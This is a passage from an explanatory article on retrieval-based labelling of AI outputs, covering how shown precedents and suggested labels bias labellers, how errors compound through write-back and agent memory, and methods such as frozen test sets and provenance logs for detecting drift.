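A suggested label influences an annotator more directly than a precedent does. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested such suggestions on 410 crowd workers. In the main task, workers tagged 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York with themes from a list of 20. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

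Without suggestions, the majority of annotators agreed with 40 per cent of GPT-4's choices of theme. When annotators saw those choices first, the figure rose to 81 to 87 per cent, depending on how the screen showed them. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent the shift. The share of GPT-4's choices that all five annotators agreed with rose from 8 per cent without suggestions to between 28 and 38 per cent with them. The number of excerpts given one theme, making decisions based on data, rose from 4 to 19.

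The annotators didn't work faster, but they felt more confident. They failed simple checks of understanding about as often as before, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the changed labels. The task had no independent right answers, and some of the changes may have been improvements. Still, if five labellers see the same misleading precedent and agree, their agreement is poor evidence that the label is right.

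The suggestions also raised the model's measured performance. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A team that tests its retrieval system against labels made with that system's precedents could overestimate the system's performance in the same way. A precedent leaves the labeller more to work out than a suggested label does, so precedents may have a smaller effect than the one Schroeder and colleagues found for suggested labels.

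### When the precedents vote

Some systems, including case law grounding and the moderation system CaseLaw, choose the label by a majority vote of the precedents. *Case as Judge* (2026) reports that CaseLaw achieved 87 to 90 per cent precision and 90 to 92 per cent recall on comments from three Reddit communities. How well majority voting works depends heavily on whether the precedents contain the same mistakes.

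Suppose there are two possible labels and five precedents, each with a 0.3 probability of pointing to the wrong one. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong when three, four or five precedents mislead:

P(wrong) = 10(0.3³)(0.7²) + 5(0.3⁴)(0.7) + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16.

A majority vote among five precedents reduces the error rate from 30 to 16 per cent if their errors are independent. But if all five share the same misleading feature, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is still wrong 30 per cent of the time. For example, five near-copies of D would all have the prescriber's agreement, and would provide no more evidence about N than D alone.

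Voting can even do worse than a single precedent. Suppose that precedents never mislead on half the items but mislead with probability 0.6 on the other half, independently for each precedent. The average probability is still 0.3, but the majority of five precedents is wrong on 68 per cent of the difficult items, or 34 per cent of all items. Using nine precedents would raise the error rate on the difficult items to 73 per cent.

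A team can check for shared errors in a sample of items with known labels. If each precedent misled independently 30% of the time, all five would mislead on only about one item in 400. If all five mislead on one item in 20, their errors are correlated, and retrieving more precedents is unlikely to help.

### Hiding past outcomes

One proposal is to show the labeller the facts of past cases, ask them to choose precedents, and only then reveal the labels. This stops them from choosing D because its label is convenient. None of these studies tested the full sequence, but Yao and colleagues tried two related remedies with models.

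In one experiment, the quarter of stored cases that the search ranked highest were given wrong labels. This shifted DeepSeek's decisions toward the wrong labels by a net 40.2 points. Hiding every label reduced the shift to 16.7 points. Replacing each label with a model's new decision, based on the facts of the case, reduced it to between 4.9 and 9.8 points. When the wrong labels were spread at random, hiding labels worked about as well as replacing them.

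These figures come from an analysis the researchers added later. On the measure they had planned to use, deciding again reduced the shift by an estimated 31 to 50 per cent, short of their 70 per cent goal, and there may have been no reduction at all. The checking model also introduced new errors.

The facts of past cases still influence the labeller when the labels are hidden. Showing labels only after the labeller has chosen a precedent does not catch a wrong label on B either, because the labeller would rightly choose B and then see the wrong outcome. Asking the labeller how they would decide B before revealing its label might catch the error, but this is still only a proposal.

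### Showing the other side and stating the difference

A team can address a one-sided set of precedents directly by including some with the opposite outcome. Meta's Class-RAG system retrieves examples from both sides, but the tests of its library and number of examples don't isolate the benefit of balance. Schroeder and colleagues suggest, but did not test, showing annotators alternatives or the model's confidence. The contrast effect also makes the result of balancing hard to predict, so a team should compare balanced and ordinary sets on borderline items before adopting either.

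A team could also require the labeller to name a difference between the new item and each precedent. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) tests the skills needed for this on simplified trade secret cases. It defines a distinction as any fact that makes a precedent fail the *a fortiori* test. The prescriber's agreement in D is a distinction by this definition.

Every model correctly listed all the distinctions for every pair of cases. But when asked which ones were significant, meaning that no other fact could make up for them, the reasoning models gave a fully correct list for only 11 to 34 per cent of pairs. When asked about one distinction at a time, they were right 65 to 92 per cent of the time. Part of this gap may come from errors accumulating across the list. One model was right about a single distinction 79 per cent of the time, and four independent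 judgments at that rate would all be right only 38 per cent of the time.

Requiring a model to name a difference is therefore too easy, since it can mention the brand of drug and still follow D. Asking separately whether each difference would change the label seems more promising. However, Zhang and colleagues gave the models ready-made lists of facts, so they didn't test whether a model would notice the prescriber's agreement in a long conversation. They also didn't test whether naming differences leads to better decisions.

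### Allowing "no precedent applies"

Labellers also need to be able to reject every case they are shown. SIROCCO's advice improved once it could reject every case it retrieved, but the option helps little if the system then uses the nearest case's label anyway, as case law grounding did.

Models may not decline to answer even when they have the option. Amiraz and colleagues told their models to decline when a passage was no help, but the models still answered more than 80 per cent of the time when given strongly distracting passages. Training on highly distracting examples raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on one set of trivia questions from 38.0 to 54.1 per cent when no passage contained the answer. The model did this by answering from what it already knew, which in labelling would correspond to going back to the principle.

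Labellers who reject precedents too readily would also lose useful guidance. When the moderation model Jev had the full list of rules, adding retrieved precedents raised its accuracy on the exact outcome by 5.2 to 22.2 points across Mazzoni and Failla's three evaluations. A team can track how often labellers choose "no precedent applies" under each principle. A high rate suggests that the repository lacks suitable cases or that the search isn't finding them, and reading a sample of the rejected precedents should show which.

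## How retrieval errors build up into unnoticed drift

Suppose a labeller follows D and wrongly marks N "acceptable", and the team adds N to the repository. A week later, a user asks how to come off a different antidepressant, and the response again leaves out the prescriber. The search returns N and D. N looks like an excellent precedent because all its deciding features match. The misleading analogy has become a wrong stored label, which labellers are much less likely to catch.

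Switching to a better definition of similarity at this point doesn't remove the errors that the old one caused. Searching by facets would have ranked D low for the new item, but it ranks N at the top, tied with B and C.

When this happens often enough, it causes hidden drift, a change in labelling that routine checks miss. Besides write-back, drift can come from a few cases that the search returns for very many items, from a change to the search, and from past decisions that stay in the repository after the team has abandoned them.

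### How inherited errors add up

A simple model, with invented numbers, illustrates the effect of write-back. Labellers work in rounds, and the precedents for each round come from the round before. In every round, labellers make fresh errors on 2 per cent of items and also inherit 80 per cent of the previous round's error rate. If *e*_t is the error rate in round *t*, and the first round starts from correct precedents,

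*e*_t = 0.02 + 0.8*e*_(t−1), with *e*₀ = 0.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (%) | 2.0 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 6.7 | 8.9 |

The error rate approaches a limit of 10 per cent, or 0.02/(1 − 0.8). At that level, labellers inherit 8 points of error and add 2, so the total stays the same. Halving the fresh errors would halve the limit to 5 per cent. Changing the inherited share has a larger effect. The limit is 4 per cent when the share is 50 per cent, and 20 per cent when it is 90 per cent.

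Real precedents come from many rounds, including early ones with few errors. If they come equally from all earlier rounds, the limit is still 10 per cent, but the error rate in round ten is only 5.6 per cent. The older cases slow the drift, which also makes it harder to notice.

The inherited share will vary in practice. Yao and colleagues' experiments suggest that wrong labels strongly influence borderline items but have little effect on clear ones, so drift should be concentrated where the principle is vague.

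### Why labellers keep agreeing

Agreement between labellers, which teams often use as a sign of quality, can stay high while errors build up. Suppose two labellers in the model see the same precedents and choose between two labels. They inherit the same errors but make fresh errors independently. In round one they disagree on about 3.9 per cent of items, so agreement is about 96 per cent. Agreement is still about 96 per cent when the error rate has risen fivefold to 10 per cent, because shared errors cause no disagreement. If all the errors were independent, agreement would fall to 82 per cent and the team would probably investigate.

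Comparing new labels with past ones is no better, because an inherited error matches its precedents. The overall violation rate may not help much either. If items like N make up 1 per cent of the work and all of them switch from "violation" to "acceptable", the rate falls by only one percentage point.

### Agents that store their own work

The closest experiments on write-back concern agents, language-model systems that carry out tasks and store their past attempts as examples. Because these agents don't label outputs, the experiments are only indirect evidence about labellers.

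Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested three. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about patient records, AgentDriver plans a car's path, and a third agent identifies attacks in network traffic. Each started with 100 or 180 stored examples and retrieved between one and four for every new task. The researchers compared four rules for what to store:

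| What the agent added to its memory | EHRAgent, success (%) | AgentDriver, success (%) | Network agent, success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Attempts close enough to the known right answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

EHRAgent and AgentDriver did worse when they stored everything than when they kept their memory fixed. Strict selection worked best for all three agents. Approval by a language model helped EHRAgent a great deal, but AgentDriver still did worse than with a fixed memory, so this kind of review can still let in enough errors to do harm.

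Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to what they call experience-following. The more closely a stored task resembled the new one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. To measure the effect of stored errors, they ran AgentDriver with the same retrieved examples but replaced the stored outputs with correct ones. When the agent stored everything, or relied on the language model's approval, the performance gap between the real memory and the corrected one widened over time. With strict selection the gap narrowed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own stored outputs than with the corrected ones.

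The widening gap is consistent with inherited errors, but it doesn't give a rate for labelling. A labeller can check a precedent against a written principle, which may reduce copying. But the strict rule worked by comparing each attempt with a known answer, which a labelling team doesn't have for new items. Most of the tests also used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, although Xiong and colleagues found similar trends on AgentDriver with two larger models.

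### Errors that return in newly written rules

Some agents also store lessons from past attempts. The labelling equivalent is a guidance note, such as "a gradual schedule is acceptable without the prescriber". If a reviewer deletes this note because it is wrong, the labels assigned under it are still in the repository. The next person or model to summarise those labels may see the pattern and write the same note again.

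In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe "error reproduction", in which a faulty stored rule influences an agent's actions, the record of those actions enters memory, and the agent later derives a new rule with the same fault from that record. Deleting the first rule leaves both the record and the new rule in memory.

Their alternative, Anti-Persistence, stores attempts and outcomes but no rules. For each task, the agent either uses past attempts directly or writes guidance from them and discards it afterwards. The researchers tested it with three open models on text simulations of household tasks, online shopping and science exercises. After ten rounds, average success was 59.9 per cent, compared with 53.5 for storing attempts alone, 49.0 for storing rules alone and 49.3 for storing both.

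Anti-Persistence also learns which kind of guidance to write, so discarding the rules may not explain the whole difference. Another comparison is more direct, because both versions used newly written guidance for the current task and differed in whether they kept it:

| Model and task | Guidance kept, success (%) | Guidance discarded, success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 26.7 | 54.7 |
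| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 34.0 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 92.7 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 47.3 | 54.0 |

This is good evidence that storing guidance can do harm, but weaker evidence that errors lead to more errors. To examine this, Wang and colleagues flagged a rule if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. In most of six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged, by up to 55 percentage points. But some rules may have been flagged because they were retrieved for harder tasks, and the researchers don't give the group sizes. They treat the result as an association, not proof of a cause.

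They also gave one model deliberately wrong rules on 30 tasks. It succeeded on 20 per cent, about one task fewer than the 23 per cent it achieved without rules. Correct rules raised success to 40 per cent. The test measured only the immediate effect of a bad rule, not whether the error returned later.

A labelling team could copy this design by storing items and labels, and writing new guidance notes whenever someone needs them. Wrong labels would still lead to further errors, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge stored attempts can. The agents could also learn from the simulated task whether an attempt had succeeded, while a labeller who marks N "acceptable" gets no such feedback.

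### A few cases that reach very many items

Drift can also start from a correctly labelled case if the search returns it too often. Let *N*_k(*c*) be the number of items that have case *c* among their *k* nearest neighbours. In a collection where every item is also a stored case, the average of *N*_k is exactly *k*, but the distribution can be very uneven.

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović showed in *Hubs in Space* (2010) that points usually appear in lists of nearest neighbours more unevenly as vectors get more dimensions. A few points, called hubs, appear in a great many lists, while others, called antihubs, appear in almost none. The researchers measured this with skewness, which is 0 for a symmetrical distribution and positive when a few values are far above the rest. For 10,000 random points and lists of five neighbours (*k* = 5), skewness rose from 0.12 in three dimensions to 5.4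 in 100. Most of the 50 real datasets were also positively skewed, and the highest value, 8.8 at *k* = 10, came from a set of 2,000 film reviews.

Hubs tend to be near the centre of a cluster, which puts them close to many other points. In a labelling repository, a hub might be a typical question about stopping medication, with few unusual details. Suppose D is a hub. At *k* = 5, labelling 10,000 new items takes 50,000 retrievals, so each case in a repository of 10,000 is retrieved five times on average. If D is retrieved 1,000 times and misleads the labeller one time in ten, it causes 100 wrong labels. An audit of stored labels wouldn't find the source, because D's own label is correct.

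The text datasets in that study used word counts, so hubs may be more or less common with a current embedding model. Ties in tag and facet searches can produce a similar pattern. If 150 cases tie and the software always breaks ties by case number, labellers see the same five every time. Choosing among tied cases at random would spread influence across more of them and make agreement between labellers more informative, since two labellers would no longer always share the same wrong precedent.

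Radovanović and colleagues note that hubs don't arise when a search returns everything within a fixed distance instead of a fixed number of neighbours. For labelling, such a search would probably return hundreds of precedents for common items and none for unusual ones. A more practical step is to count how often the search returns each case and have someone review the most frequent ones, checking whether each case's label is right and which items it is a misleading precedent for.

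### When the search itself changes

A new embedding model gives every case a new vector and can change every item's neighbours on the same day. Suppose the old model ranked B first for items like N, and the new one ranks D first. Labellers start marking such items "acceptable", although the repository and the principles haven't changed. All the labellers switch together, so agreement between them doesn't fall.

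Revising the tag list or changing the model that extracts facets can have the same effect. With write-back, restoring the old version won't fully undo the damage, because labels made in the meantime are now precedents.

Before an upgrade, the team can run both versions on a sample of items and measure neighbour overlap:

overlap(*x*) = |old(*x*) ∩ new(*x*)| / *k*,

where old(*x*) and new(*x*) are the sets of *k* cases that the two versions return for item *x*. If three of five precedents stay the same, the overlap is 0.6. The team should also count the items for which the majority label among the precedents changes, since replacing one violation with a similar violation may make no difference.

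An average overlap of 0.95 might mean that 95 per cent of items keep all their precedents and 5 per cent lose all of them. If those 5 per cent all involve the same principle, its labels could change sharply, so the team should report overlap separately for each principle. Overlap also can't show which version is better. Both versions may return D for N, giving perfect overlap and the same wrong label. Testing them on pairs like N and N′, which differ in one deciding feature, would reveal such errors.

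### Decisions that outlast the rule behind them

Suppose a panel decides that a stock closing line about seeing a doctor does count as pointing the user back. F, which labellers decided the other way, is no longer a valid precedent, and neither are other cases whose labels depended on the same question. If the team corrects only F, the search will keep returning the others.

A similarity score won't identify abandoned decisions, because they are usually similar to the ones that replaced them. In *CaseFacts*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2026) looked for contradictions between short legal claims drawn from different US Supreme Court cases. In their sample, 95 per cent of the contradictions had a cosine similarity between about 0.70 and 0.95. But when they used a language model to check all 199,203 pairs selected from that range, it classified only 1,946 (about 1 per cent) as contradictory.

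Putta and colleagues abandoned an older, off-the-shelf model for detecting contradictions because it did so badly. Instead, they used a larger language model, court records and the dates of the rulings to decide which claims later cases had overruled. Human checkers accepted only about three-quarters of the "overruled" claims, compared with about nine-tenths of the others.

In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders*, Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided general case-law search partly for this reason. They cite an estimate that higher courts reverse about 7.8 per cent of lower-court decisions, and say that detecting overturned cases automatically is an unsolved problem. Their tool for New Jersey public defenders searches the office's own briefs and guidance that includes alerts about overturned cases.

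A labelling team has an easier job because it makes its own changes. It can store the version of the principle with each label and exclude labels made under older versions. But this filter misses changes that nobody records as a new version, such as a manager's answer in a chat channel. It also lets through new labels that follow outdated reasoning, such as F's, because they carry the current version number.

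### Tracing an error to the labels it influenced

When the team finds a wrong label, it needs to know which later labels that case may have affected. A similar need arises in case-based reasoning, where programs solve new problems by adapting past solutions. Leake and Whitehead (2007), in *Case Provenance*, observed that these programs routinely stored new cases without recording how they had derived them, and proposed keeping this information, especially where feedback arrives late. In experiments on two datasets, they found that the recorded information helped in extending corrections to related cases and in deciding where to direct maintenance work. Leake and Dial (2008), in *Using Case Provenance to Propagate Feedback to Cases and Adaptations*, applied this idea to feedback on both the cases and the changes a program makes when adapting them.

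For each new label, a team could log the cases that the labeller saw, their order and labels at the time, and the versions of the search and the principle. If the team later finds that N's label is wrong, it can then:

1. correct N's label
2. find every item for which the search returned N, and have someone relabel it without N
3. repeat the second step for each label that changes.

Suppose the search returned N for 40 items, and relabelling changes six of them. If those six were returned as precedents for another 70 items, the team has 110 items to review so far, instead of the whole repository.

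Somebody has to find the first error before the log can be used this way. The log also contains only the cases that the search returned, so if an error happened because B was missing from the results, the log won't point to B. And a labeller may have seen N and ignored it. Asking labellers to mark the precedents they relied on would leave fewer cases to check, but people don't always know what influenced them. The link between old and new cases is more definite in case-based reasoning, where a program derives the new case from the old one.

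### Finding errors that labellers share

To find drift that agreement can't reveal, the team needs some labels that don't depend on the current repository. One source is a frozen test set, labelled by people who understand the principle and haven't seen precedents. The team keeps these items and any near-copies out of the repository. Labellers periodically receive the test items among their ordinary work, along with precedents from the current search. A rise in errors suggests that something in the process has changed.

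Small sets will miss the early stages of drift. With 200 items, the model of inherited errors predicts about four wrong labels in round one and seven in round two, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 2,000 items, it predicts 40 and 72, a much clearer difference. A frozen set also contains only the kinds of item that existed when the team built it, so it can't detect drift in how people label a new kind of agent behaviour, for example. Human labellers may also start to recognise old items.

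The team can check new items for drift by having a second group label a random sample of them without seeing precedents. In the model, labellers who see precedents still disagree with each other on 3.9 per cent of items as the drift develops. But if the second group makes only fresh errors, on 2 per cent of items, disagreement between the groups rises from 3.9 to 11.6 per cent.

Real labellers without precedents would probably make more mistakes than this, because the principle is vague and precedents often help. The two groups would therefore differ from the start, and the warning sign would be a widening gap. Since the gap alone doesn't show which group is right, someone who hasn't seen the precedents should then decide a sample of the disputed items. This check works poorly if the group without precedents has already picked up the drift. Experienced labellers remember past decisions, and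 a model trained on the drifted labels may reproduce those labels' errors without any precedents in its prompt. New labellers, or a model from before that training, would be safer for the comparison.

### Reviewing labels before and after write-back

Checking labels before they enter the repository reduces the share of errors that later rounds inherit. In the model, if reviewers catch half of all wrong labels, each round inherits 40 rather than 80 per cent of the previous round's error rate, and the error rate levels off at 3.3 rather than 10 per cent. But reviewers who see the same precedents as the labellers may miss the errors inherited from those precedents. If they catch half the fresh errors and none of the inherited ones, the error rate levels off at 6 per cent. At least some reviewers should therefore decide the item from the principle before they see the precedents or the proposed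 label.

Reviewing each entry separately also doesn't guarantee that the collection will be useful. In another test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 check each rule before an agent stored it, which raised success on shopping tasks from 38.7 to 46.0 per cent. But adding the approved rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0 to 44.0 per cent. The researchers give no uncertainty estimate for either result, so the exact sizes of these changes may not be reliable.

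The team can also judge stored cases by the labels they lead to. Xiong and colleagues removed an example if an agent had retrieved it at least five times and performed poorly on average when using it. When they measured success against known answers, this improved all three agents, raising EHRAgent's score from 38.9 to 42.7 per cent. When a language model judged success instead, the network agent's score fell from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent, since a poor judge can remove good examples.

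In a labelling repository, this method could identify D as a source of errors even though D's own label is correct. But it depends on later corrections, so it would miss a case that led to errors nobody has noticed. Deleting D would also remove the best precedent for N′, where the prescriber really has agreed. A better repair is to keep D and note that it applies only if the prescriber agreed and the response refers the user back.
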